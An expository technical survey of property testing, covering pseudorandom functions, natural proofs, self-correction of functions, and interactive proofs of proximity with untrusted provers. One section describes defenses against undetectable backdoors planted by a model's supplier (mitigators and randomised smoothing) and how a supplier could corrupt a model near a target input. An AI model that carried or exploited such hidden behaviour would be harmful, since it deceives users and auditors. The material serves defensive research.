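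The intersection of two easily tested properties can be hard to test. Goldreich and colleagues start with a property F that requires on the order of N queries. They form one new property by adding to F every function whose value on the all-zero input is 0, and another by adding to F every function whose value there is 1. Changing at most one value gives any function either new property, so both are trivial to test. But the functions that have both properties are exactly those in F. The union of two easily tested properties remains easy to test, because a tester can run the tests for both with a reduced error probability and accept if either accepts.

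A broad class of properties has fast testers: those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can decide by reading the table once from beginning to end. Raskhodnikova cites a theorem by Alon, Krivelevich, Newman and Szegedy that 1/epsilon queries are enough for these properties, up to logarithmic factors. One example is the property that a table of zeros and ones is sorted. Ilan Newman extended the class to machines whose rules may change from entry to entry, still with a number of queries that does not depend on N. The extension fails if these machines may read each entry twice, because Eldar Fischer and Newman found a property that such a machine can decide but that no constant number of queries can test.

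The conversion of Ben-Sasson and colleagues shows that a constant number of queries is enough to test a property defined by linear equations exactly when some way of drawing a small set of entries at random reveals a violation in every far table with at least constant probability. Small violations must therefore exist, which rules out Sudan's polynomials, and they must be common enough to find, which rules out the sparse random constraints.

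Some small violations are less well hidden but still take many queries to find. Goldreich and Ron studied graphs in which every vertex has three neighbours, and asked whether the vertices can be split into two groups with no edge inside either group. A graph that is far from having such a split contains a short odd-length cycle, which proves that no such split exists. But in a graph with a million vertices, a tester needs on the order of 1,000 queries, the square root of the number of vertices.

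If a property is not linear, a tester with two-sided error may not need to find a violation. The test for majority, for example, only estimates the share of ones.

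## Pseudorandom functions and what no efficient tester can detect

The lower bounds so far count only queries and allow the tester unlimited computing time. For some properties, a few hundred answers contain all the information the tester needs, but no feasible computation can extract it. The standard examples come from cryptography.

### The distinguishing game

A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a family of functions F_s, one for each key s. Anyone who knows the key can compute F_s(x) quickly, but without the key no efficient procedure can tell F_s from a random function. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Silvio Micali made the second condition precise in 1984 with a game:

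1. A coin toss decides what f is. On heads, f is F_s for a randomly drawn key s. On tails, f is a completely random function, with an independent random value for every input.
2. A distinguisher that knows neither the coin nor the key queries f on inputs of its choice. It may choose later queries in the light of earlier answers.
3. The distinguisher accepts or rejects.

A distinguisher's advantage is the difference between its probabilities of accepting a pseudorandom function and a truly random one. Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions* measures security by the distinguisher's size, which limits both its queries and its computation, and by the largest advantage that any distinguisher of that size can have. In the usual theoretical definition, every polynomial-size distinguisher has an advantage that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length.

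Alan Turing had informally issued a similar challenge. He wrote a small program for a Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its output for new numbers.

The encryption standard AES is a well-known candidate pseudorandom function. It scrambles blocks of 128 bits under a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and Bogdanov and Rosen know of no significant weakness in it. Its predecessor, DES, had only 56-bit keys. Matsui's attack on DES exploits correlations between XORs of input bits and XORs of output bits, and uses 2^43 (about nine trillion) queries.

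PRFs exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm has a noticeable chance of finding an input that produces the same output. This looks like a much weaker requirement than pseudorandomness, because a one-way function only has to hide one secret, while a PRF must show no detectable pattern in its answers to a distinguisher's queries.

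### Enough answers, too little time

A PRF F with 128-bit keys, 128-bit inputs and one-bit outputs defines the property "f is F_s for some key s". A tester with unlimited time can query f on any 168 distinct inputs, try all 2^128 keys, and accept if one of them reproduces every answer. It never rejects a function that has the property. A random function agrees with any given F_s on all 168 inputs with probability 2^−168, so the tester accepts a random function with probability at most 2^128 · 2^−168 = 2^−40, or about one in a trillion.

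A tester must also reject functions that are closer to the property than a random function is. Eliminating candidates by querying random inputs, as in the learn-first method, takes 313 queries for epsilon = 1/4 and about 9,000 for epsilon = 1%.

At a billion billion keys per second, trying all the keys would take about ten trillion years. If F is pseudorandom, no efficient tester can work, even one that avoids this search. Suppose there were an efficient tester for epsilon = 1/4. It would accept F_s with probability at least 2/3, whatever the key. There are only 2^128 keys, so by the same counting argument as for a property of 2^(N/10) functions, a random function is almost certainly 1/4-far from every F_s. The tester would therefore accept a random function with probability barely above 1/3. Its advantage in the game would be almost 1/3, which contradicts the assumption that F is pseudorandom.

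The property's query complexity is thus at most a few hundred for epsilon = 1/4, but every efficient tester fails, no matter how many queries it has time to make.

### Why linear functions are different

There are also 2^128 linear functions on 128 bits. They form a keyed family in which the key is the set of bits that are XORed, and ruling out candidate keys takes as many queries as it does for the PRF. But one round of the three-query linearity test distinguishes a linear function from a random one with an advantage of about 1/2, because a linear function always passes and a random function passes about half the time. Finding the key is also easy, because each answer is a linear equation in the 128 key bits, and a computer can solve 168 such equations in a few million steps.

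The size of the class therefore doesn't determine how long testing takes. Linear functions satisfy an identity that connects their values at three inputs, and the tester can find such inputs. A PRF cannot satisfy any identity of this kind, because if an efficient procedure could find a few inputs on which the values of F_s obeyed some checkable relation noticeably more often than random values do, it would win the game.

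The identity is useful even when it holds only approximately. Suppose noise flips each value of a linear function with probability 10%. The function then passes about 76% of linearity rounds, so a distinguisher that chooses its queries soon detects it. The task is much harder for a distinguisher that receives values only at random inputs. Bogdanov and Rosen list noisy linear functions as a conjectured weak PRF, meaning one that is secure against such passive distinguishers. The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman for this problem takes time exponential in about n/log n.

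Limited memory handicaps a passive distinguisher even without noise. Raz proved that such a distinguisher, with memory well below the order of n² bits, needs exponentially many random samples to tell a linear function from a random one. The proof relies on no unproven assumption.

### Testing for small circuits

The same argument applies to the property of having a small circuit, which may seem less artificial than the key-matching property. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. There are fewer than 2^290,000 circuits with 128 input bits and at most 10,000 gates. Crossing off candidates therefore takes about 20 million queries at epsilon = 1%, far fewer than the 2^128 entries in the table.

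Suppose some PRF has circuits of at most 10,000 gates. A tester for this circuit size has to accept every F_s, and it has to reject almost all random functions, because there are too few small circuits for many random functions to be close to one. An efficient tester would therefore win the distinguishing game.

Relaxing the task doesn't help. Suppose the tester must accept functions with circuits of 10,000 gates but need only reject functions that are 1/4-far from everything a circuit of 10^30 gates can compute. A random function on 128 bits is almost certainly that far from all of them, so an efficient tester for the relaxed task would still distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones.

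### Learning and testing

Any efficient learning algorithm for a class gives a distinguisher for every PRF in that class. The distinguisher runs the learner on f, draws a fresh random input x, and accepts if the learner's prediction matches f(x). If f is F_s and the learner is 99% accurate, the distinguisher accepts with probability 99%. If f is random, f(x) is independent of the earlier answers, so the distinguisher accepts with probability 1/2, apart from the tiny chance that the learner has already queried x. Bogdanov and Rosen show that a learner only slightly better than guessing is enough to break a PRF.

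Jackson's algorithm learns every OR of polynomially many ANDs of input bits or their negations, so no pseudorandom function can have that form. Conversely, if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all functions with polynomial-size circuits, even if it can choose which inputs to query.

However, a class can be hard to learn but easy to test. Goldreich and colleagues give an example based on permutations p_a that are easy to compute but hard to invert, such as those in RSA encryption. Given x, the function f_a returns the number a and the y for which p_a(y) = x. To predict f_a at a new input, a learner would have to invert p_a. A tester only has to compute p_a(y), check that it equals x, and check that a is the same each time. On the order of 1/epsilon random examples are enough. This test is more convenient than the three-value identity for linear functions because each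 answer can be verified by itself.

Limited time also separates two models of learning on bit strings that are equivalent when time is unlimited. In the first, the learner receives random examples from an unknown distribution and must then predict most further examples correctly. In the second, an adversary chooses the order of the examples, and the learner must make few mistakes overall. With unlimited time, a learner can succeed in the second model by predicting the majority vote of all candidates that fit the examples so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of these candidates, so a learner that starts with 2^128 candidates makes at most 128 mistakes.

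In *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, Avrim Blum used pseudorandom functions to construct a class that efficient learners can learn in the distribution-free model but not in the mistake-bound model. The important examples form a very long sequence. From any one of them, a learner can compute the labels of all later ones, but not of earlier ones. After 99 random examples, the learner can use the earliest one it has seen to label about 99% of what the distribution produces. If an adversary presents the sequence backwards, however, the learner is wrong nearly half of the time. It still fails if it can also make queries of its own choosing.

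### Natural proofs

Pseudorandom functions also limit what kinds of proof can show that a problem needs large circuits. Such a proof usually finds a property that separates the hard function from all functions with small circuits. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that the properties in many known proofs have two features, which the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a set of lecture notes, works through case by case:

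- Largeness: a random function has the property with noticeable probability.
- Constructivity: given query access to f, a procedure can decide whether f has the property in time polynomial in N, the size of the table.

One example comes from the proof that the XOR of n bits has no small AND/OR circuit of constant depth, where depth is the number of layers of gates. The separating property is that f takes different values at the two ends of at least a third of the cube's edges. XOR changes value across every edge and a random function across about half of them, but a function with a small constant-depth circuit changes across far fewer. A procedure can compute this fraction by reading the table, or estimate it by querying both ends of random edges.

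Razborov and Rudich call a property with both features "natural." If every function with a small circuit lacks a natural property, then checking for that property distinguishes any PRF with small circuits from a random function. So if sufficiently secure PRFs exist, no natural property can separate a hard function from all functions with small circuits. This limit doesn't apply to the XOR proof because constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates are too weak to compute a secure PRF.

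This argument needs a very secure PRF, because the procedure may read the entire table. According to the University of Ottawa notes, a key much longer than the input can provide that security. The construction starts from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. If a generator with k-bit seeds resists attacks of size 2^(k/10), there is a PRF on n bits with a 400n-bit key that resists attacks of size 2^(20n). At n = 20, the key has 8,000 bits and the table has about a million entries. A distinguisher could read the whole table and compute for up to about 2^400 steps and still have practically no advantage.

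The theorem does not rule out circuit lower bounds whose proofs lack one of the two features. Natural properties can also help build algorithms. Carmosino and colleagues used one to learn constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and XOR gates in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly more than polynomial.

### Hiding from k queries without any assumption

A family of functions can also defeat testers with unlimited time but few queries. A family is k-wise independent if, for a random key, its values on any k inputs are uniform and independent. A tester that makes k queries then receives answers with exactly the same distribution as those from a random function. *Hardness-Preserving Reductions via Cuckoo Hashing* (2021) calls such families the information-theoretic analogue of PRFs.

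For example, treat each 128-bit string as an element of a field with 2^128 elements, and let f be a polynomial of degree at most 999 with random coefficients. For any 1,000 distinct inputs and any 1,000 values, exactly one such polynomial fits, so all lists of 1,000 answers are equally likely. But those answers also determine the polynomial, so a tester can efficiently compute every other value by interpolation. A random function would match the computed value at the next input with probability only 2^−128.

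A key for this family has 1,000 coefficients, or 128,000 bits. Long keys are unavoidable, because k independent one-bit answers require at least k random bits. A PRF with a 128-bit key therefore can't be 129-wise independent, and it relies on the tester's limited time instead.

| Family | Key length | Queries that expose it, with unlimited time | Queries that expose it, with limited time |
|---|---|---|---|
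| Linear functions on 128 bits | 128 bits | 3 per round | 3 per round |
| Polynomials of degree at most 999 | 128,000 bits | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| PRF with one-bit outputs | 128 bits | 168 | No feasible number |

*Property Testing via Set-Theoretic Operations* (2010) uses polynomials of very high degree to construct a property that takes at least on the order of √N queries to test, as does its complement.

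### A planted collision

A function can look random and still lack properties that random functions almost always have. Suppose f takes 128 bits and returns 383 bits, and its users need it to be injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. A random function with these input and output lengths is injective except with probability at most 2^−128.

Bogdanov and Rosen show how to make a pseudorandom function that is never injective. They pick a secret non-zero input a and change the value of F_s at a to F_s(0), so every function in the family has a collision. A distinguisher can notice the change only if it queries a, and a billion queries hit a random 128-bit input with probability about 3 in 10^30. The altered family is therefore still pseudorandom.

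If the original function was injective, the altered one differs from it in only one entry, so a tester for injectivity may accept it. But a tester can also miss collisions in functions that are far from injective. Suppose a function gives x and x + a the same value for every x, where a is secret, and its values otherwise look random. At least half of its table must change to make it injective, yet a tester sees a collision only if it queries two inputs that differ by a. A billion queries form about 5 × 10^17 pairs, and the chance that any of them differs by a is about 1.5 in 10^21. Even with unlimited time, a tester needs on the order of √N queries to have a good chance of finding a collision.

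Testing can't certify injectivity here, but one can build it in. Bogdanov and Rosen add H(x) to F_s(x) bit by bit, where H is drawn from a 2-wise independent family with its own key. Two given inputs x and y collide in the sum only if H(x) + H(y) equals F_s(x) + F_s(y), which has probability 2^−383. There are fewer than 2^255 pairs of inputs, so the sum is injective except with probability below 2^−128. This holds for every F_s, including one with a planted collision.

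### How much depends on the assumption

The hardness of testing for small circuits depends on the existence of one-way functions. Proving that they exist would also prove P ≠ NP. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find a key that fits the tester's 168 answers, because a proposed key is quick to check. It could likewise find a small circuit that fits a list of answers.

In *Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States*, Cavalar, Goldin and colleagues (2025) prove that the assumption is necessary as well as sufficient for a related problem, in which a tester receives samples and must decide whether they come from a known distribution on n-bit strings. This can take on the order of √(2^n) samples if the source can be anything, but if the source is an efficient algorithm, polynomially many are enough for a tester with unlimited time, even when the samples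 are correlated.

Efficient testers for all efficiently generated distributions exist if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Cavalar and colleagues replace the known source's random bits with the output of a pseudorandom generator. The resulting distribution is far from the original, but no efficient tester can distinguish the two.

Other gaps between the number of queries and the running time depend on more specific assumptions. Ferreira Pinto and colleagues studied the time needed to estimate a function's distance from the nearest halfspace, a function that is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. In four dimensions, with an unknown input distribution, on the order of 1/epsilon² queries are enough for accuracy epsilon. They proved that if the k-SUM conjecture holds, the running time must still be about 1/epsilon³. The conjecture is a proposed limit on how fast an algorithm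 can find k numbers in a list that add up to zero.

Without relying on any unproven assumption, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues construct properties whose testing time far exceeds their query complexity. They take a decision problem that provably needs a long running time and use an error-correcting code to encode its yes-instances as tables. A tester has enough queries to read the encoded instance, but must then solve the problem. Unlike a PRF, this construction does not produce quickly computable functions that look random.

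### What remains testable

PRFs do not interfere with tests for linearity, low degree or dependence on few inputs. An efficient tester must treat F_s almost exactly like a random function, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish the two. The linearity test, for example, rejects F_s in about half of its rounds, and that verdict is correct. PRFs are an obstacle only for properties on which F_s and a random function should get different verdicts.

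The hardness result for small circuits concerns the worst case. Efficient testers can recognise some functions with small circuits, such as linear functions and juntas on few bits. A procedure that runs several of these tests can accept many functions with small circuits, but it can't accept every function with a small circuit and still reject random ones.

*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) characterises what an efficient tester can do with a constant number of random samples. Blais and Yoshida had shown in 2019 that, without a time limit, a constant number of random samples is enough to test a property if, up to changes of distance epsilon, the property depends only on f's average over each part of some fixed division of the inputs into a constant number of parts. Majority is the simplest case, with all inputs in one part.

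A tester for such a property sorts its samples into the parts and estimates the average in each. If the parts have no simple description, sorting a single sample can take exponential time. Dwork and Tankala prove that an efficient tester exists exactly when, again up to distance epsilon, one can choose the parts so that a small circuit computes which part an input belongs to. For example, testing whether f is usually 1 on inputs that start with 1 is easy because the circuit only has to read the first bit.

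## Correcting a function's faults without detecting them

A linearity test can show that a function f probably agrees with some linear function g on more than 99% of inputs. It doesn't show whether f(a) equals g(a) at a particular input a, and querying f at a again only returns the same answer. Self-correction means computing g(a) for any input a, given that f differs from g on at most a small share delta of inputs, even if an adversary chose those inputs and a is one of them.

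### Linear functions

The corrector draws a random input r and computes f(a + r) − f(r), the estimate used in the majority argument for the linearity test. This equals g(a) if both values of f are correct. For any a, both r and a + r are uniform, so the estimate is wrong with probability at most 2·delta. The corrector repeats this for several rounds, each with a fresh r, and outputs the majority result. For delta = 1%, five rounds (ten queries) give the wrong answer with probability below one in 10,000.

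The method works only when delta is below 1/4. Two different linear functions disagree on half of all inputs. A function that matches both where they agree, and matches each on half of the inputs where they disagree, is at distance 1/4 from both, so there is no single correct linear function to recover.

The corrector recovers the nearest linear function, which may not be the intended one. If a program should XOR bits 1 and 3 but always XORs bits 1 and 4, it passes the linearity test, and self-correction still returns the XOR of bits 1 and 4. *Testing Correcting* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore paired the corrector with a test of whether the program computes the intended function.

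Some testers use self-correction as a subroutine. Bshouty and Haddad apply it to a function G that is close to one returning a single unknown bit of its input, or that bit's negation. For random u, the XOR of G(u) and G(u + a) usually equals that bit of a, even in the negated case, because the two negations cancel.

### Polynomials

Let g be a polynomial of total degree d over the integers modulo a prime above d + 1. The corrector now uses a random line through a:

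1. Draw a random direction b.
2. Query f at a + b, a + 2b and so on up to a + (d + 1)b.
3. Find the polynomial p(t) of degree at most d that fits these d + 1 values, and output p(0).

Along the line, g is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, and its value at t = 0 is g(a). Suppose d = 2 and g equals t² + 1 on the line. Without access to this formula, the corrector reads the values 2, 5 and 10 at t = 1, 2 and 3. Only one polynomial of degree at most 2 fits them, and its value at 0 is 3·2 − 3·5 + 10 = 1, which equals g(a). The weights 3, −3 and 1 come from the third difference used in the low-degree test.

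Each queried point is uniform, so all d + 1 values are right with probability at least 1 − (d + 1)·delta. Alam and Saalmann (2026) state in *Backdoors in ML* that a round therefore succeeds with probability at least 2/3 if delta is at most 1/(3(d + 1)). That allows faults on 11% of inputs for d = 2, but only 0.33% for d = 100. For the method, Alam and Saalmann cite *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* by Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991).

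A single wrong value among those read on the line makes the round's output wrong. If f returns 6 instead of 5 at t = 2, the corrector outputs −2. Reading extra points lets the corrector recover from such an error. With the five values 2, 6, 10, 17 and 26, t² + 1 is the only quadratic that fits four of them, because any two quadratics that each fit four of the five values agree on at least three points and are therefore identical.

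Over bits, the corrector uses the subspace from the degree test instead of the line, and takes the XOR of the values at every point in the subspace except a. For d = 10 this takes 2,047 queries, and the same argument works only if at most about 0.016% of inputs are faulty.

Self-correction also shows that some problems are as hard on typical inputs as on the worst ones. The permanent of an n × n matrix has the same formula as the determinant but with plus signs throughout, so it is a polynomial of degree n in the entries. The University of Washington's *finite fields, random self-reducibility of permanent, ip* shows that an algorithm that errs on at most a fraction 1/(3(n + 1)) of random matrices (about 3% for n = 10) can be turned into one that is probably right on any given matrix. Sudan and Tauman (2002) credit the result to Richard Lipton.

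### Random self-reducibility

These correctors all rely on random self-reducibility. A function g is randomly self-reducible if one can compute g(a) from its values at a few random inputs, each uniform on its own. The inputs must depend on one another, since independent ones would have no connection to a. A round that makes k queries fails with probability at most k·delta. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) traces the definition to 1984 work by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali.

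Small changes to the setting can break the simple reductions. Suppose the inputs are still strings of n bits, but g is a weighted sum of the bits with real weights. Adding two inputs bit by bit as numbers can produce a 2, which is not allowed in an input, and adding them modulo 2 no longer adds the values of g. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) shows how to correct such functions with about log n queries when up to nearly 1/4 of the values are wrong.

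Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan had already shown that a constant number of queries is not enough. If the input bits are written as +1 and −1, f can be wrong wherever the number of +1s differs from n/2 by more than n^0.51, because only a tiny share of inputs are that unbalanced. To find g at the all-ones input, the corrector must write that input as a weighted sum of balanced inputs. The entries of the all-ones input add up to n, but those of a balanced input add up to at most 2·n^0.51 in absolute value, so some weights must be large. With q queries the weights can't exceed roughly q^q, so q must be at least on the order of log n/log log n.

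Many familiar functions satisfy suitable identities. Erata and colleagues built a tool in which a language model proposes identities and a symbolic algebra program checks them. It found reductions for 64 of 80 functions from mathematics and machine learning. One of the 80 is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any real number into a value between 0 and 1. If the output is p, then p/(1 − p) equals e^x, so dividing this ratio at x + r by the ratio at r gives the ratio at x. Failing to find an identity doesn't prove that none exists. Even with an identity over the real numbers, the corrector must still choose its queries so that they rarely hit faults.

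### From correcting programs to cleaning models

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trained machine-learning model can have hidden behaviour that no efficient algorithm can find by querying it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) use random self-reducibility to remove the effects of such behaviour without looking for it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

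Their procedure, called a mitigator, can query the suspect model f and draw correctly labelled random examples. For each true distribution of labelled examples, the defender fixes a distribution of clean models that doesn't depend on f. Whenever f's average error is below a set limit, the mitigator must meet two conditions:

- Security: its output has almost the same distribution as a clean model, whichever f it received.
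- Accuracy: its output has a low average error.

The supplier of f then has almost no influence on the predictions the user receives. The mitigator must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could discard f and train a new one. A global mitigator outputs a whole model, and a local one outputs only the label for one chosen input.

The defender can check f's average error on a modest number of labelled examples. Security depends on the assumption that the true labels have a known kind of structure. The labels may be noisy, so the aim is a prediction that doesn't depend on the supplier's choices, even where no exactly right answer exists.

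### Labels with large Fourier coefficients

The global mitigator works for inputs that are uniform strings of n bits. It assumes that the true labels are close to a function h whose Fourier coefficients are all either 0 or at least tau in size. The majority of three bits is an example with tau = 1/2. The mitigator has three steps:

1. Find the sets of bits on which f has a large Fourier coefficient.
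2. Estimate the coefficient of each of these sets from fresh, correctly labelled examples.
3. Output the sum of the corresponding parity functions, weighted by the estimates.

Step 1 uses an algorithm by Goldreich and Leonid Levin. One version builds candidate sets one bit at a time. For each partial choice, it estimates the sum of the squared coefficients of all sets that match, and it drops the choice if that sum is too small. The squared coefficients of all sets add up to at most 1, so few partial choices remain at any stage.

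Under the theorem's conditions, each coefficient of f differs from the corresponding coefficient of h by at most tau/3. A coefficient of size tau or more in h therefore has size at least 2·tau/3 in f, and a coefficient that is 0 in h has size at most tau/3 in f. A cut-off between these two values yields the same list of sets for every permitted f. The mitigator uses nothing else from f, so the supplier cannot affect the result.

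Decision trees of depth log₂ n satisfy the assumption with tau = 2/n. The mitigator handles them in polynomial time, while the best general method Goldwasser and colleagues cite for learning them from random examples takes time n^(log n).

However, f must already be extremely accurate. For trees of depth 10, tau is 1/512, and the theorem applies only if f disagrees with the labels on at most one input in 38 million. Better constants would not relax this requirement much, because the technique appears to need a squared error below tau², which here means an error rate below about one in a million.

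### Real-valued labels

The local mitigators work for inputs that are uniform in a bounded n-dimensional convex set, such as a ball. Suppose the labels are close to a linear function and the user wants the label at a point a. The usual method, querying a random point r and a − r, fails because a − r may lie outside the set. Even when it lies inside, its distribution depends on a, so a supplier who knows a could place faults where the second query is likely to fall.

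The mitigator solves this with correlated sampling. It draws a uniform point x and follows the line from a through x to the boundary of the set, at distance t from a. It then draws a second point on this line, at distance r from a with probability density n·r^(n−1)/t^n. This second point is also uniform in the set. The mitigator extrapolates from f's values at the two points to estimate f at a, repeats the process, and takes the median of the estimates.

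A point drawn uniformly along the line would have the wrong distribution. If a is the centre of a ball in 100 dimensions, half of such points would fall within half the radius of a, a region that contains less than one part in 10^30 of the ball's volume. With the correct density, half of the points lie between 98.6% and 99.7% of the way from the centre to the surface.

The two points are therefore usually close together and far from a, so extrapolation magnifies small errors by a factor of order n. At n = 100, the theorem guarantees a label accurate to within 0.1 only if f is within 0.00005 of the correct label on 99% of inputs. On the remaining 1%, f can be arbitrarily wrong. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n examples.

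If the noise in the true labels is benign, the mitigator can use labelled examples to estimate and subtract any systematic error the supplier introduced. The supplier then can't push the average prediction up or down, and errors grow by a factor of order n^0.9 instead of n.

For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator draws d + 1 points on the line and interpolates, as over finite fields. The error can grow by a factor of order (n·d²)^d. For a quadratic in 100 dimensions, the constants in the proof mean that f must be about four billion times more accurate on typical inputs than the answer the user wants.

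Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the goal is to recover the true value. In the 100-dimensional unit ball, the degree-4 polynomial (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre, is below 0.01 on more than 99% of the volume but equals 1 at the centre. If f is 0 everywhere, it is a good approximation of both this polynomial and the constant 0, so querying f can't show whether the right value at the centre is 1 or 0.

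### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a more widely applicable defence for models that sort inputs into classes. It queries the model on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise added, and outputs the most common label. Alam and Saalmann cite a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter for the case of two labels. If the noise has standard deviation sigma and the most common label has probability p, no change to the input smaller than sigma·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the output, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For sigma = 0.5, this limit is 1.16 when p is 99% but only 0.13 when p is 60%. More noise can raise the limit, but it also makes different inputs harder to tell apart, which lowers p.

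Smoothing doesn't require the labels to follow an algebraic rule, but most of the model's answers near the input must be right. A supplier can make the model wrong throughout a neighbourhood of the target, and the smoothed model will be wrong there too. In 100 dimensions, corrupting the whole inner ball of half the radius doesn't measurably change average accuracy. Smoothing at the centre with small enough noise queries only corrupted points, while correlated sampling almost never queries one.

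### Which labels have enough structure

Even with access to f, mitigation doesn't always need less data than retraining. If the true labels follow no pattern, each query reveals one label and nothing about the others, just as a random example does. Goldwasser and colleagues also use a theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that no general reduction in data is possible for a mitigator that must work under every input distribution. A learner can treat a large enough labelled sample as the whole distribution and answer the mitigator's queries from it.

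Labels produced by a PRF cause a similar problem, because no efficient procedure without the key can predict one of them from the others.

The positive results cover uniform inputs and labels close to a few mathematical families, which doesn't describe photographs or sentences. Correcting a language model this way would require turning a question into several random ones, each distributed like the questions on which the model is usually right, and then working out the original answer from the answers to those. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether mitigation is possible for broader families of labels that are common in real data.

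## Checking a claim with the help of an untrusted prover

Self-correction works only for functions whose values follow an algebraic rule. For other functions, a verifier with few queries can ask someone who already knows f. For example, the company that sells a model can evaluate it far more often than an outside auditor can, but it has a reason to lie about the results. Asking is still useful because catching a lie can take far fewer queries than finding the answer alone.

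### A collision that a prover cannot hide

Consider again the 128-bit function that gives x and x + a the same value for a secret a. Showing that it isn't injective takes a tester on the order of √N queries, about 2 × 10^19. A verifier with a prover can do it in a handful of rounds:

1. The verifier draws a random input x and queries f(x).
2. It sends the value f(x), but not x, to the prover.
3. The prover names an input, and the verifier rejects unless that input is x.

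If f is injective, only one input has the value f(x), and a prover that knows f can name it. Here two inputs have that value. The prover can't tell which one the verifier drew, so it is wrong at least half the time, and seven rounds expose the collision with probability above 99%. In general, if a function is epsilon-far from injective, the verifier rejects it in each round with probability at least epsilon/2.

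Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld, in *Fast approximate PCPs*, used this protocol to check that a list has no repeated entries. In one of their examples, a website shows advertisers a list of its visitors, and the advertisers want to know that it hasn't padded the list with duplicates.

Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013), in *Interactive proofs of proximity*, developed the general theory. In an interactive proof of proximity, a verifier with query access to f exchanges messages with a prover and then accepts or rejects, subject to two conditions:

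- if f has the property, an honest prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3;
- if f is epsilon-far from the property, the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does.

The second condition must hold even for a prover that knows the whole table and has unlimited computing power. The verifier can rely only on its own queries and on coin tosses that the prover can't see. A tester is the special case in which the verifier ignores the prover.

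Rothblum and colleagues proved that about √N queries and √N bits of communication are enough for every property that many processors working in parallel can decide very quickly. One such property is Sudan's polynomials of degree at most N/2. When N is a million, √N is 1,000, while a one-sided tester has to read more than 500,000 entries. The number of rounds grows as a power of log N. A two-round version uses about N^(3/4) queries, or about 32,000 for the same N. For some properties, every two-round protocol needs at least about √N queries and bits of communication in total.

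### Proofs in writing

A prover can also write its argument down once, for any number of verifiers. Gur and Rothblum showed that written proofs that the verifier reads in full can be exponentially more powerful than testing alone, but exponentially weaker than interaction. For some properties, even a proof as long as the table hardly reduces the number of queries.

A probabilistically checkable proof of proximity is a written proof that a verifier checks by querying a few of its bits and a few entries of f. The verifier must be likely to reject an epsilon-far function whatever the proof contains. Fischer and Fortnow put such a proof inside the tables that ordinary testers can check quickly but tolerant testers can't.

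Ben-Eliezer, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Hard properties with (very) short PCPPs and their applications*, constructed properties for which every tester needs on the order of N queries, but a verifier with a written proof needs only a constant number. The proof's length is N times an iterated logarithm of N, with the number of iterations chosen in advance. For N equal to a million, three base-2 logarithms make this factor about 2. Each further logarithm shortens the proof but increases the number of queries, which still doesn't depend on N.

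The construction starts from Sudan's polynomials, but the known proofs for this property are longer than the table by a power of log N. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues therefore replaced each value with a long encoding. A reader must query a constant share of the encoding to learn anything about the value, unless there is a proof, which lets a few queries confirm it. The encodings make the table so long that a proof about the original values adds little to the total length. The encodings also use polynomials, though much smaller ones, and need their own proofs. Repeating the construction on these smaller polynomials brings in the next logarithm.

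No proof much shorter than the table could achieve this. Suppose a proof of L bits were enough. A tester without a prover could run the verifier's checks on the order of L times, so that any given false proof would pass with probability well below 2^−L. It could then try all 2^L possible proofs against the same answers from f and accept if any passed. This would take only on the order of L queries to f, so L must be at least on the order of N.

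### Checking a claimed share

Suppose a prover claims that f is 1 on a share sigma of its inputs. The verifier should accept if the claim is off by at most epsilon₁ and reject if it is off by more than epsilon₂. If g is the gap epsilon₂ − epsilon₁, the verifier needs only about 1/g queries with the prover's help, while a tester without a prover needs on the order of 1/g² queries to estimate the share to within g.

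1. The verifier draws about 1/g² random inputs and sends them to the prover.
2. The prover reports the value of f at each of them.
3. The verifier rejects if the average of the reports is more than epsilon₁ + g/4 away from sigma.
4. The verifier picks about 1/g of the inputs at random, queries f on them itself, and rejects if any value differs from the report.

Let epsilon₁ be 1% and epsilon₂ be 3%, so g = 0.02. The prover claims that f is 1 on 90% of inputs, but the true share is just below 87%. With probability 95%, the share of ones in a sample of 73,800 inputs is within half a percentage point of the true share, and so at most 87.5%. To pass step 3, the reports must average at least 88.5%. Each false report moves the average by 1/73,800, so the prover has to falsify at least 1% of the reports, or 738 of them. It doesn't know which reports the verifier will check, and 299 checks find at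 least one false report with probability 95%.

Without a prover, the same decision takes about 18,400 queries. Leaving out constant factors, the comparison is 50 queries against 2,500.

The verifier needs fewer queries because it searches for errors in the prover's reports instead of making the estimate itself. An honest prover's reports contain no errors, so a single mismatch proves that the prover lied. The prover must report its values before learning which inputs the verifier will check, or it could report those truthfully and lie about the rest. It also must not choose the sample, since it could pick mostly inputs on which f is 1.

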